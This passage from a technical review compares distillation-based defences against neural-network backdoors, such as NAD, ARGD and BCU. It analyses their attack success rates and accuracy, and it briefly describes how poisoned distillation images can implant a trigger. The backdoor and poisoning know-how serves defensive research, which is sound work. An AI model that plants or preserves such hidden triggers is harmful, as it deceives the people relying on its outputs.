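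Part of this improvement may come from longer training. With batches of 64 images, 10 epochs give about 80 updates on 500 images, 390 on 2,500 and 1,560 on 10,000. If Li and colleagues kept to 10 epochs throughout, the student with the least data also got the fewest updates. A defender with 500 images might do better with more epochs, although longer training has its own risks.

Even with a larger clean set, Li and colleagues prefer a fine-tuned teacher to one trained from scratch. At 20%, the teacher trained from scratch lowered the ASR by only 0.15 points more than the fine-tuned one, and it lowered accuracy by 2.5 points more.

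Xia and colleagues also varied the amount of clean data. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR), then clean accuracy, both as percentages averaged over six attacks. Before repair, the average ASR was 87.53% and the average clean accuracy was 81.66%.

| Clean data | NAD | ARGD | Fine-tuning | Mode connectivity repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.38 / 64.06 | 3.58 / 76.57 | 7.78 / 76.04 | 41.34 / 79.88 |
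| 5% | 5.70 / 79.04 | 2.41 / 80.38 | 6.29 / 79.31 | 17.49 / 79.10 |
| 10% | 5.18 / 80.69 | 3.01 / 81.21 | 6.66 / 80.75 | 14.21 / 80.29 |
| 20% | 3.91 / 82.31 | 2.64 / 82.52 | 4.38 / 82.17 | 7.01 / 82.06 |

In these tests, increasing the clean data from 1% to 5% mainly improved clean accuracy, which rose by 15 points. More data hardly changed the attack success rate (ASR) after neural attention distillation (NAD), which was already low with 1% of the data.

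The amount needed also depends on the kind of network. For networks that classify graphs, *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* reports much larger amounts, with fine-tuning needing 20% of the data to bring the attack's success below 25%, and distillation needing 15%. It calls that much clean data impractical to obtain.

### Two accounts of NAD with 500 images

At 1%, Li and colleagues report an ASR of 35.93% and an accuracy loss of 4.69 points, so much of the backdoor survived in a network that otherwise worked well. Xia and colleagues tested the same method and measured an ASR of 6.38% and an accuracy loss of 17.6 points. The backdoor was nearly gone in their test, but the network misclassified more than a third of ordinary images.

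The low ASR is probably due more to Xia and colleagues' backdoors than to NAD. Fine-tuning alone reduced their average ASR to 7.78% with 1% clean data and to 6.29% with 5%, whereas Li and colleagues' average with 5% was 37.36%. The gap is widest for Trojan, which fine-tuning reduced to 3.57% in Xia and colleagues' study and 71.76% in Li and colleagues'. Xia and colleagues trained their fine-tuning baseline for ten more epochs than the teacher, but Li and colleagues trained theirs until it converged, so training length is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

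Some of Xia and colleagues' attacks were also weaker before repair. Their clean-label attack succeeded 45.94% of the time and Blend 79.42%, against more than 99% for both in Li and colleagues' networks. This is surprising because Xia and colleagues report a higher poisoning rate, 20% for every attack except Refool, while Li and colleagues used 5% to 10%. For the clean-label attack, the 20% can't be a share of the whole training set, because the attack poisons only images of the target class, which makes up 10% of CIFAR-10. If it means 20% of the target class, the attacker poisoned only 2% of the data, which might explain the weak backdoor.

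None of this explains the loss of accuracy. A poor teacher doesn't explain it either, because fine-tuning on the same 500 images left an accuracy of 76.04%, 12 points above the NAD student. A more likely cause is the weight $\beta$ on the attention loss. A larger $\beta$ removes more of the backdoor but lowers accuracy more, and Xia and colleagues' result differs in that direction. Their students also finished below their teachers in the experiment with weak teachers, which would be expected if the attention loss dominated. They write that they used Li and colleagues' settings and released code, but Li and colleagues chose $\beta$ separately for each attack. A value that suits 2,500 images may be too large for 500.

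The outcome that Li and colleagues report is more dangerous for a defender. The defender can see a drop to 64% accuracy on clean images and reject the repair, but a network with about 79% accuracy looks successful even if the attack still works on one triggered image in three.

### Long training and repeated rounds

Training for longer may not remove what is left of the backdoor. In Li and colleagues' 20-epoch runs against BadNets and the clean-label attack, the student's clean accuracy first dropped, then recovered within a few epochs and levelled off. With further training, the student became more like its teacher, and part of the backdoor returned.

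It isn't obvious how this happens, since the student still sees no triggers. It may be because both networks started from the same weights. As the student matches the teacher more closely on clean images, its weights may also move closer to the teacher's, including those that respond to the trigger. If so, a teacher trained from scratch should not restore the backdoor, however long the student trains, although it could continue to lower the student's accuracy. Also, the published schedule cuts the learning rate tenfold every two epochs, leaving it at only 0.000001 after ten epochs, so the run can't have followed that schedule to the end and still changed much in the second half.

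Early stopping on clean accuracy is meant to end training after accuracy recovers but before the backdoor returns. It works only if the two events happen in that order, which Li and colleagues showed for two attacks on one network. A small clean set also makes it harder to tell when accuracy has levelled off. If a defender with 500 clean images tests on 100 of them, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

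The evidence that repeated rounds bring the backdoor back is weaker, just a rise of about 2 points in some of Li and colleagues' runs against BadNets. They suggest that one round aligns the backdoor neurons with the benign ones, and that further rounds make the network focus on the trigger again. But the two equivalent runs in their comparison of attention operators differed by more than 5 points, so the rise may be chance, and it is safer to conclude only that repetition did not help.

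### Several untrusted teachers

Since 2024, researchers have tried several ways to get a better teacher. One is to apply a stronger repair to the suspect network before it becomes the teacher. *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (2024) compared fine-tuning with three other repair methods (fine-pruning, ANP and MOTH) on encoders, which turn images into features for other people's classifiers. The fine-tuned teacher still gave the best results.

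Another approach is to combine several networks, on the assumption that different attackers will use different triggers. Heydari, Mansouri and Mahmoudi-Aznaveh (2025), in *Backdoor Defense via Aggregation of Outsourced Models using Multi-Stage Knowledge Distillation*, assumed the worst case, in which every available network has a backdoor. They trained seven networks on overlapping parts of CIFAR-10 and gave each its own trigger, all with the same target class. They made three of the triggers similar. They then trained a new network on 4,000 clean images to match both the seven networks' average logits and the true labels. This network then taught a smaller student on the same images.

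| Network or method | Average ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Network with no backdoor | 2.9 | 85.3 |
| Average of the seven outputs | 12.0 | 83.9 |
| Majority vote of the seven | 5.1 | 83.1 |
| New teacher | 2.6 | 68.6 |
| Final student | 5.4 | 66.8 |

The final student's ASR on CIFAR-10 is 5.4%. The 2.6% that the abstract gives as the method's result is the teacher's ASR. A simple majority vote among the seven networks has about the same ASR as the student and 16 points more accuracy, but the defender has to keep and run all seven, which have about 57 million parameters in total, compared with the student's 2.8 million.

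It is also unclear how much the seven networks helped remove the backdoor. The new teacher learned only from clean images, so it might have ignored the triggers even without those networks. Heydari and colleagues don't report results for a network trained on the 4,000 images and their labels alone, which would have been a useful comparison. They attribute the loss of accuracy to the small clean set and the difficulty of CIFAR-10. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, both the teacher and the student had an ASR of 0.1% and an accuracy of 98.9%.

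*MultiKD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses several teachers in federated learning, where participants train a shared model without sharing their data. A central server merges the participants' models, so a malicious participant can introduce a backdoor into the shared model. The merged model is the student, and every participant's model is a teacher, including the malicious ones. The server compares the student's attention maps with each teacher's on a small clean set and averages the loss over all teachers. It also matches the relations between layers and trains the student on the true labels.

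Zhang and colleagues argue that the server doesn't need to identify the malicious teachers, because a backdoored model behaves normally on clean inputs and its attention maps for those inputs still contain useful information about the task. That explains why such teachers do little harm, but not why they would remove a backdoor the student already has. Across four graph datasets and four attacks, the ASR after MultiKD ranged from 0.11% to 8.60%, and the highest value is slightly above the 8% limit given in the abstract.

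The lowest of these figures, an ASR of 0.11%, is odd. It comes from the NCI1 dataset, on which the purified model had an accuracy of 69.39%. NCI1 has two classes, so any misclassified graph from outside the target class is assigned to the target class, and a clean model with this accuracy and evenly spread errors would have an ASR of about 31%. The purified model instead almost never chose the target class when the trigger was present. It may favour the other class in general, or the trigger may now push it towards that class.

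In *Fend for Yourself!*, Zhu, Mao and colleagues have each honest participant purify the shared model after downloading it, without relying on a trusted server. The participant uses knowledge from its own earlier training as the clean reference.

### Outside teachers and clean answers

A teacher can also come from outside the suspect network's training. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP, a widely available model that can classify images by comparing them with written descriptions. The suspect network learns to match CLIP's predictions, which don't depend on the attacker's data. The method also uses separate losses to relearn clean images and unlearn poisoned ones, so its results don't measure the value of the teacher alone. CLIP is useful as a teacher only for classes it recognises reasonably well.

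The suspect network can itself provide clean answers when the trigger is absent. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a frozen copy of the model answers each prompt without the trigger, and the student learns to give the same answer with and without it. *TMT* (2026) does the same for models that control robots. This trains the student directly on triggered inputs, which NAD cannot do, but the defender must first recover the trigger.

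Every method that relies on a clean set needs that set to be free of tampering. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, 2025) showed that an attacker who can tamper with the distillation images can give a student a strong backdoor even when its teacher has none. The attacker adds triggers to images that the clean teacher already assigns to the target class, often because the attacker has altered them to get that classification. The student then learns from the teacher's answers to associate the trigger with that class.

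## Matching feature maps, channel correlations and relations between layers

An attention map discards most of a layer's output. The last group of layers in Li and colleagues' network produces 64 channels of 8 × 8 positions, or 4,096 activations for each image, while its attention map has only 64 numbers. A repair could instead match all the activations, or a summary that keeps different information, such as which channels are active together or how much the maps of two layers differ. When Li and colleagues matched all the activations, almost the whole backdoor survived, even though a fuller comparison with the teacher might be expected to remove more of it.

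### Matching the activations directly

Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, were the first to train a student on a teacher's intermediate activations, which they call hints. Their students had more layers than the teacher but far fewer channels, and such networks were hard to train from outputs alone. They chose one layer from the middle of each network and minimised

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hint}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\| F_T - r(F_S) \big\|_2^2 ,$$

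where $F_T$ and $F_S$ are the feature maps of the teacher and the student. The function $r$, called the regressor, is a small extra layer that converts the student's feature map to the shape of the teacher's. This stage trains only the regressor and the student's layers up to the chosen one. A second stage then trains the whole student on the true labels and the teacher's softened outputs.

The regressor is a convolution because a fully connected one would need far more weights. For two feature maps, each with 64 channels and 8 × 8 positions, a fully connected regressor would need 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or nearly 17 million. A convolution that processes one position at a time needs 64 × 64, or 4,096.

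The method worked well for compression. On CIFAR-10, a student with about 2.5 million parameters reached 91.61% accuracy, while its teacher, with about 9 million, reached 90.18%. On the MNIST digits, a student with about 30,000 parameters had an error of 1.9% when trained on labels alone, 0.65% with the teacher's outputs and 0.51% with hints as well. Romero and colleagues warn that hints can constrain the student too much, especially in its deeper layers, so they chose the middle.

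In backdoor repair, the student usually has the same architecture as the teacher, so the feature maps already have the same shape and the loss needs no regressor:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}}^{\,l} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\| F_T^{\,l} - F_S^{\,l} \big\|_2^2 .$$

The loss is zero only if every channel has the same activation in both networks at every position. FitNets has a looser condition because its regressor can reorder and mix channels, so a student can reach zero loss with the teacher's channels in a different order.

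In ordinary distillation, the extra detail in full activations doesn't seem to help much. Zagoruyko and Komodakis compared matching full activations with matching attention maps, using FitNets-style losses and one-position regressors. Both losses made training much faster, but matching attention maps improved the student's final accuracy considerably more than matching full activations, which improved it only minimally.

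### What each representation keeps

The difference between these losses is easiest to see if the feature map is written as a table $F$ with a row for each of the $C$ channels and a column for each of the $N = H \times W$ positions. Two products of this table with itself are useful:

$$F^{\top}F \quad (N \times N) \qquad\text{and}\qquad G = FF^{\top} \quad (C \times C).$$

The entry of $F^{\top}F$ for positions $m$ and $n$ is $\sum_i F_{i,m}F_{i,n}$, which is large when the same channels are strongly active at both positions. The diagonal entries, where $m = n$, are $\sum_i F_{i,m}^2$ and form the squared-sum attention map. NAD therefore matches only the diagonal of $F^{\top}F$, after normalisation.

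The other product, $G$, is the Gram matrix. Its entry for channels $i$ and $j$ is $\sum_m F_{i,m}F_{j,m}$, which is large when the two channels are strongly active at the same positions. Its diagonal gives each channel's total squared activation. The sum runs over all positions, so the Gram matrix records which channels are active together but not where in the image this happens. The attention map keeps the positions and loses the information about individual channels.

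Take the teacher's layer from the worked example for NAD, with channels (2, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 2, 1). Then

$$F^{\top}F = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 & 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 & 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 & 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 & 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 2 \\ 2 & 6 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the attention map is the diagonal of the larger matrix, (4, 2, 4, 2). Suppose the teacher has these activations and the student differs from it in one of four ways. The table gives NAD's normalised attention loss, the plain distance $\|F_T - F_S\|_2$ between the feature maps, and the same kind of distance between the Gram matrices.

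| Change in the student | Attention loss | Feature distance | Gram distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two channels are swapped | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Positions 1 and 2 are swapped in both channels | 0.45 | 2 | 0 |
| The activation of 2 at position 3 is in channel 1 instead of channel 2 | 0 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| Every activation is twice as large | 0 | 3.46 | 26.83 |

Swapping the two channels gives a feature distance of 4, because each channel contributes a squared difference of 8. The Gram matrix stays the same only because both channels have the same sum of squares. If the second channel were (0, 1, 2, 3), the diagonal entries of the Gram matrix would be 6 and 14. Swapping the channels would then reverse their order and give a Gram distance of 11.3.

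The third row shows more clearly what an attention map leaves out. In the teacher, the strong activations at positions 1 and 3 belong to different channels, so the layer has detected two different patterns. In the student, both belong to channel 1, so the layer has detected the same pattern twice. The attention maps are identical, but the next layer would receive different information.

The large numbers in the last row are a practical problem. A Gram matrix contains products of activations, so doubling the activations quadruples its entries. Without normalisation, a loss on feature maps or Gram matrices can therefore depend mostly on the overall scale of the activations, and its weight in the total loss has to account for this.

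None of the three comparisons directly reveals a channel that responds only to the trigger. On a clean image, such a channel is a row of zeros in $F$, so it adds nothing to the attention map or the Gram matrix.

### Channels as an unordered collection

Huang and Wang's *Like What You Like* (2017) gives a reason not to match feature maps entry by entry. It treats each channel's map as one point in a space with $N$ dimensions, so that a layer with 64 channels becomes a cloud of 64 points. Matching the points directly ignores how densely they lie in different parts of the space. The paper therefore compares the two clouds as distributions, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This measure takes the average similarity of points within each cloud and subtracts the similarity between the clouds:

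$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{C_T^2}\sum_{i,i'} k(f_T^{\,i}, f_T^{\,i'}) + \frac{1}{C_S^2}\sum_{j,j'} k(f_S^{\,j}, f_S^{\,j'}) - \frac{2}{C_T C_S}\sum_{i,j} k(f_T^{\,i}, f_S^{\,j}).$$

Here $f^{\,i}$ is the map of channel $i$, and the kernel $k$ measures the similarity of two maps. The student's channels don't have to correspond to particular channels in the teacher, and the two networks can have different numbers of channels.

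The choice of kernel determines what the loss compares. Leaving aside normalisation, a linear kernel, $k(x,y) = x^{\top}y$, reduces the formula to

$$\Big\| \frac{1}{C_T}\sum_i f_T^{\,i} - \frac{1}{C_S}\sum_j f_S^{\,j} \Big\|_2^2 .$$

If no activation is negative, these averages are the attention maps with power $p = 1$. With the polynomial kernel that the paper uses, $k(x,y) = (x^{\top}y)^2$, the formula becomes

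$$\Big\| \frac{1}{C_T}F_T^{\top}F_T - \frac{1}{C_S}F_S^{\top}F_S \Big\|_2^2 .$$

This compares the whole of $F^{\top}F$, whose diagonal is the squared attention map. The off-diagonal entries show whether the same channels are active at two positions, so this loss would detect the change in the third row of the table above. It still ignores the order of the channels. The paper's third kernel, a Gaussian, is sensitive to finer details of how the points are distributed.

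These losses range from loose to strict. Matching attention maps fixes the strength at each position, matching $F^{\top}F$ also fixes how positions are related, and matching raw feature maps fixes every value. For the last group in Li and colleagues' network, the three losses match 64 numbers, 2,080 distinct numbers and 4,096 numbers per image, respectively.

### Raw activations in backdoor repair

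Li and colleagues ran NAD against BadNets with raw activations in place of attention maps. The attack success rate fell only from 100% to 98.44%, whereas with attention maps it fell to 3.81%. Clean accuracy was about the same, at 82.66% with raw activations and 81.85% with attention maps.

The result is also much worse than that of plain fine-tuning, which reduced the ASR of the same attack to 17.18%. Both methods train the student on the clean labels, so the feature loss must have prevented most of the change that fine-tuning would have made. The fine-tuned teacher and the student probably have similar activations on clean images from the beginning, so a strict loss keeps the student close to where it started. The teacher's own ASR was presumably near 17%, but matching its activations on clean images did not give the student the teacher's weaker response to the trigger.

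Li and colleagues give several reasons for preferring attention maps. They plotted the 64 channels of the last group for one triggered image and found that the trigger activated its corner in many channels. An attention map adds up these scattered responses into a single measure of the trigger's effect. They also argue that attention maps are easier to match because they have fewer dimensions. These points are plausible, but the plot shows a triggered image, while the loss compares only the attention maps of clean images.

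Their main argument is that attention maps provide a gradient for backdoor neurons even when clean images don't activate them. The formula supports only part of this. For the squared-sum map, the gradient with respect to one activation is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial F_{i,m}} = 2\,F_{i,m}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_m},$$

where $A_m$ is the map's value at position $m$. If $F_{i,m}$ is zero, so is the gradient, and a completely silent neuron gets no signal from this loss.

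Matching attention maps can change a backdoor neuron that is weakly active on clean images, even if it already agrees with the teacher. Suppose a backdoor channel has an activation of 0.1 at some position in both networks. The feature loss gives it no direct gradient there because the two values are equal. The gradient from the attention loss depends partly on $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial A_m$, which is the same for all channels at that position. If the student's total activation there is too high, this gradient pushes every channel down in proportion to its strength, including the backdoor channel. If the total is too low, it pushes them all up, so the change need not weaken the backdoor.

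The gap of 95 points is too large to be ordinary variation between runs. But it comes from one attack on one small network, and the effect of a feature loss depends heavily on its weight. With a very small weight, the repair would be little more than fine-tuning, which leaves an ASR near 17%. Testing several weights would show whether matching raw activations can remove a backdoor or, at best, does no harm.

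### Attention relation graphs

In 2022, Xia and colleagues published Attention Relation Graph Distillation (ARGD), which keeps NAD's attention maps and adds comparisons between layers. They argue that matching each layer separately ignores how attention changes through the network, and that this lost information matters most when clean data are scarce. The teacher is again a fine-tuned copy of the suspect network. For each image, ARGD builds one small graph for the teacher and one for the student.

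The nodes of each graph are attention maps, one for each chosen layer. Xia and colleagues average the squared activations over channels:

$$T^{\,i} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} |F_c^{\,i}|^2 .$$

Their network is WRN-16-1, as in NAD, so each graph has three nodes, one after each group of layers. An edge joins every pair of nodes, which gives three edges. The value of an edge is the distance between the two maps:

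$$E^{ij} = \big\| \Gamma(T^{\,i}) - \Gamma(T^{\,j}) \big\|_2 .$$

The function $\Gamma$ resizes the maps to the larger of their two sizes, because a 16 × 16 map can't be subtracted from a 32 × 32 one. Xia and colleagues describe the edges as similarities, but with this formula a larger value means the maps are less alike.

ARGD then uses three losses:

- The **node loss** is NAD's attention loss, averaged over the layers.
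- The **edge loss** is the average squared difference between the student's edge values and the teacher's.
- The **embedding loss** compares every layer of the student with every layer of the teacher. It multiplies each distance by a weight that the method learns during distillation.

The node and edge losses detect different errors. Suppose that, after resizing, the teacher's maps at two layers are (2, 1, 2, 1) and (2, 2, 1, 1). The teacher's edge is the distance between them, $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. If all the student's map values are twice as large, the node loss is zero because normalisation removes the difference. But the student's edge is 2.83, so the edge loss is $(2.83 - 1.41)^2 = 2$. If the student instead has the teacher's first map and (2, 1, 1, 2) as its second, its edge is again 1.41. The edge loss is then zero although the second map is wrong, but the node loss is positive.

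An edge is a single number, so three edges can't determine maps with more than a thousand positions in total. Once the node loss has made the normalised maps equal, any remaining difference between the edges must come from each layer's overall activation strength. Much of what the edge loss adds to NAD may therefore be information about activation strength, which NAD's normalisation removes, in addition to the relations between layers that Xia and colleagues emphasise.

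The weights in the embedding loss come from a small learned comparison. For each attention map, ARGD averages the map down to a fixed size, multiplies it by a learned matrix and applies an activation function. This produces a vector, $R^{\,i}$. The method then scores how well layer $i$ of the student corresponds to each layer $j$ of the teacher and turns the scores into weights with a softmax:

$$\beta^{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\big( (R_S^{\,i})^{\top} w_j\, R_T^{\,j} \big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{emb}} = \sum_{i,j} \beta^{ij}\, \big\| \Gamma(T_S^{\,i}) - \Gamma(T_T^{\,j}) \big\|_2 .$$

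The weights for each student layer add up to 1. The matrices are used only during training and are not part of the purified network.

This loss can be above zero even when the student is a perfect copy of the teacher. In the example above, if each layer divided its weight equally between the two teacher layers, an exact copy would have an embedding loss of 1.41, because each layer would have to resemble both of the teacher's maps at once. The loss reaches zero only if each layer puts all its weight on the matching teacher layer. Since training can change the weights as well as the student, it may move the weight to whichever teacher map is already closest. If that map is at the same layer, the embedding loss becomes another version of NAD's loss without the normalisation.

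The total loss is the cross-entropy on the clean labels plus the three terms, all with a weight of 1. This is surprising because the attention loss in NAD needs a weight in the thousands. The edge and embedding losses can be larger because they use maps without normalisation, but their size depends on the strength of the activations and so may vary between networks.

### ARGD against six attacks

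Xia and colleagues tested ARGD with 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data. They trained with each method for 10 epochs at an initial learning rate of 0.1. The table gives the ASR and, in the last two columns, clean accuracy, both in per cent.

| Attack | ASR before repair | Fine-tuning | NAD | ARGD | Accuracy after NAD | Accuracy after ARGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.00 | 4.56 | 3.29 | 2.10 | 77.98 | 79.81 |
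| Trojan | 99.81 | 3.57 | 2.91 | 1.97 | 77.03 | 79.60 |
| Blend | 79.42 | 3.08 | 2.33 | 0.12 | 79.09 | 80.47 |
| Clean-label | 45.94 | 11.42 | 9.56 | 5.32 | 79.66 | 80.18 |
| SIG | 99.98 | 9.12 | 11.78 | 1.83 | 79.63 | 80.56 |
| Refool | 100.00 | 5.96 | 4.02 | 3.12 | 80.87 | 81.67 |
| Average | 87.53 | 6.29 | 5.70 | 2.41 | 79.04 | 80.38 |

The NAD figure for BadNets is probably a misprint, because the average of 5.70% and the improvement that Xia and colleagues report for this attack both imply about 3.6%.

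ARGD had the lowest ASR and higher accuracy than NAD on all six attacks, and this consistency is the best evidence that the additional losses help. It also trained slightly faster, levelling off by the fifth epoch, while NAD and fine-tuning took six or seven. In Xia and colleagues' ablation, most of the improvement over NAD came with the edge loss.

The size of the benefit is less certain. About half of ARGD's average advantage comes from SIG, where NAD did worse than plain fine-tuning. NAD reduced SIG's success rate to 2.52% in Li and colleagues' experiments, so Xia and colleagues' result may reflect the weight or the particular run more than a general weakness of attention matching. On BadNets, Trojan and Refool, ARGD's advantage is roughly 1 to 1.5 points. NAD's results there were already close to the success rate of about 2.2% for a clean network with similar accuracy, so ARGD had little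 room to improve on them.

The abstract reports that ARGD reduces the ASR by up to 94.85% compared with NAD. This is a relative reduction on Blend, where the ASR falls from 2.33% to 0.12%, or about two percentage points. An ASR of 0.12% is oddly low. It means that the network assigns about 11 of the 9,000 test images from outside the target class to that class, whereas it would assign about 195 if its errors at ARGD's accuracy were spread evenly across classes. As with MultiKD's result of 0.11%, the trigger may now steer the network away from the target class, or the network's ordinary errors may fall in other classes.

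Xia and colleagues also compared the graphs for one triggered BadNets image. The edges between successive layers were 0.890 and 0.873 in the teacher, 0.913 and 0.794 in the ARGD student, and 0.984 and 0.734 in the NAD student. The ARGD student was closer to the teacher on both edges. Agreement with the teacher on relations between layers can therefore extend to a triggered image, even though training used only clean ones. One image isn't enough to establish how often this happens or whether it causes the lower ASR.

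### Feature distillation since 2025

NAD and ARGD both combine a feature loss with a loss on the outputs, and both take the maps from the end of each group of layers. Researchers studying ordinary distillation have recently questioned both choices.

Cooper, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation*, argue that losses on the logits interfere with feature matching. Logits have only as many dimensions as there are classes, so they carry much less detail than a feature map. Earlier researchers had also found that the gradients of the two kinds of loss can point in different directions, and had responded by switching off the feature loss at times. Cooper and colleagues instead train the student's layers, up to the deepest one they match, only on the teacher's features. The cross-entropy on the labels trains only the part of the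 student after that layer.

This makes the choice of layers much more important, because the labels can no longer correct a poor target. Cooper and colleagues therefore score each teacher layer by

$$Q = S + \sqrt{I \cdot E}$$

and match the four layers with the highest scores. Separation, $S$, is the average similarity of images from the same class minus that of images from different classes. Information, $I$, is high when images of the same class still differ from one another in many dimensions. Efficiency, $E$, is low when the activations are larger than they need to be to keep the images apart, which in their experience makes training unstable. In the convolutional networks, information and efficiency rise through the earlier layers and then fall as separation increases, and the best layers lie around the transition.

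They tested the method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with four teacher-student pairs that included convolutional networks and vision transformers. It improved accuracy by up to 15% over standard approaches, with the largest benefit on Tiny ImageNet, the hardest dataset. Training the other methods for almost five times as long did not close the gap. Without the logit losses, the student failed to converge in 6 of 12 cases with the usual choice of layers. But for one pair of networks, the usual layers gave better results without those losses than the layers chosen by the scoring rule, on both CIFAR datasets.

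Cooper and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary images, not the ASR, so the effect on repair is uncertain. In repair, the student starts as a trained network, so it would probably be less likely to fail to converge. But imitating the teacher more closely does not necessarily help a defender. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the NAD student often ended with a weaker backdoor than its teacher, and the strict feature loss preserved the student's backdoor. Removing the cross-entropy from the early layers would also remove the training signal that makes plain fine-tuning work against at least some attacks. Removing it would be more promising with a teacher that never had a backdoor. It would be useful to repair the same backdoored network with and without the cross-entropy in those layers, using both kinds of teacher, and measure the ASR each time.

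For language models, Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026), in *DistillLens*, criticise the feature loss itself. Squared error treats a difference in any direction as equally important, although two differences of the same size can have very different effects on the words that the model predicts. They therefore convert each intermediate layer's activations into probabilities over the vocabulary, using the matrix that normally does this at the last layer. They compare the teacher's probabilities $p$ with the student's $q$ by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

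$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{JSD}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q).$$

This loss stays the same if teacher and student are swapped, unlike the KL divergence in ordinary distillation. Dhakal and colleagues argue that the loss penalises the student both for giving a word too much probability and for giving it too little.

They distilled GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters into two smaller versions. Each score is the average, over five sets of instructions, of Rouge-L, which measures how much an answer overlaps with a reference answer. FDD (Gong et al., 2025) also compares intermediate layers but uses the ordinary, asymmetric KL divergence.

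| Student | Outputs only | With squared error | With FDD | With DistillLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 million parameters | 17.56 | 20.38 | 17.94 | 21.12 |
| 340 million parameters | 21.02 | 21.26 | 20.98 | 23.72 |

Plain squared error gave about four-fifths of the improvement for the smaller student but less than a tenth for the larger one, so the form of the loss mattered much more for the larger student. The number of layers had a less regular effect. In the smaller student, matching a single intermediate layer raised the score to 20.62, matching two to four layers gave slightly lower scores, and matching five gave the best result.

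Dhakal and colleagues measured the quality of the answers, again not the ASR. Their loss would have an advantage in repair because it ignores activation differences that do not affect the words predicted at that layer, which might leave the student freer to change than a raw feature loss does. However, such a difference can still affect the output through later layers. A backdoor could use it to carry information about the trigger, and this loss would not constrain it directly even if the defender had triggered inputs.

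## Matching outputs while resetting part of the network

NAD and ARGD start with a student that has the whole backdoor and a teacher that the defender has already fine-tuned. Pang and colleagues' Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data (BCU) uses the unrepaired suspect network as the teacher. The student is a copy of that network with some weights replaced by random numbers, and it learns to reproduce the teacher's logits on clean images.

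### Resetting weights and relearning the outputs

The defender first chooses a reset ratio $\delta_l$ for each layer $l$. For every weight in that layer of the copy, the defender draws a random number between 0 and 1, and gives the weight a new random value if the number is below $\delta_l$. In symbols,

$$W_l^{S} = (1 - m_l)\odot W_l^{T} + m_l \odot W_l^{R},$$

where $W_l^{T}$ are the teacher's weights and $W_l^{R}$ the random ones. The mask $m_l$ is 1 for each weight to reset and 0 for the others, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

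Training then minimises only the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's temperature-softened probabilities. There is no classification loss, so the images don't need labels. NAD needs labels both to fine-tune the teacher and to train the student.

The reset is necessary because an exact copy of the teacher would already match its outputs and learn nothing. Resetting weights damages both ordinary classification and the response to the trigger. Pang and colleagues expect training on clean images to restore only ordinary classification.

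The network is ResNet-18, which has an initial convolution, eight residual blocks and a final classification layer. The reset ratio is 1% in the initial convolution and the first two blocks, 3% in the next two blocks, 9% in the next two, 27% in the last two and 10% in the classification layer. The last two blocks contain about three-quarters of the network's weights, so more than nine-tenths of the reset weights are there.

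BCU scatters these resets, so every channel changes somewhat. In the last block, about 1,240 of the 4,608 incoming weights change in each channel of a convolution. Pruning removes whole channels and has to identify which ones to remove first.

### Three ways to distribute the reset

Pang and colleagues compared their reset ratios with a uniform ratio and with one that decreases with depth. All three schemes reset about 20% of the network's weights. The table gives the ASR (%) on CIFAR-10 after 100 epochs of training with 2,500 clean images. The IAB attack generates a different trigger for each image. Each figure in the main experiments is an average over 14 backdoored networks with different target classes and random seeds, so these results are more reliable than most of those for NAD.

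| Attack | Before repair | Even reset | More in shallow layers | More in deep layers (BCU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.93 | 4.88 | 2.38 | 3.00 |
| Blend | 100.00 | 4.54 | 3.32 | 4.90 |
| IAB | 91.35 | 1.72 | 2.68 | 1.96 |
| Clean-label | 99.55 | 4.18 | 1.05 | 1.81 |
| SIG | 95.09 | 0.58 | 1.07 | 0.91 |
| WaNet | 97.15 | 7.35 | 2.17 | 9.86 |
| Average ASR | 97.18 | 3.87 | 2.11 | 3.74 |
| Average clean accuracy | 92.74 | 91.39 | 86.30 | 91.59 |

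BCU's reset ratios are barely better than resetting every layer equally, by 0.13 points in attack success rate (ASR) and 0.20 points in accuracy. Resetting shallow layers more than deep ones lowered ASR the most, but it also lowered accuracy by over six points. Most of its advantage in ASR comes from the WaNet attack.

The shallow reset was also much more severe for the layers it affected. The first six blocks have only a quarter of the weights, so they must lose a large share of them to bring the total to 20%. If the last two blocks had a reset ratio of 10%, for example, the others would need an average of about 50%. The drop in accuracy may therefore come from resetting so much of the early layers, and a milder shallow reset might do better. Pang and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of low-level features, such as edges and textures, that the student cannot easily recover by matching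 outputs alone.

More clean data did not always remove more of the backdoor. With 5,000 images, average accuracy rose to 92.11%, but average ASR also rose, to 4.87%. This increase came entirely from WaNet, whose ASR went from 9.86% to 16.67%. On the GTSRB traffic-sign dataset, doubling the data raised the ASR of SIG from 1.59% to 6.31%, although the average over all six attacks was only 1.26%. As in Li and colleagues' longer NAD runs, closer imitation of the teacher may have restored part of the backdoor.

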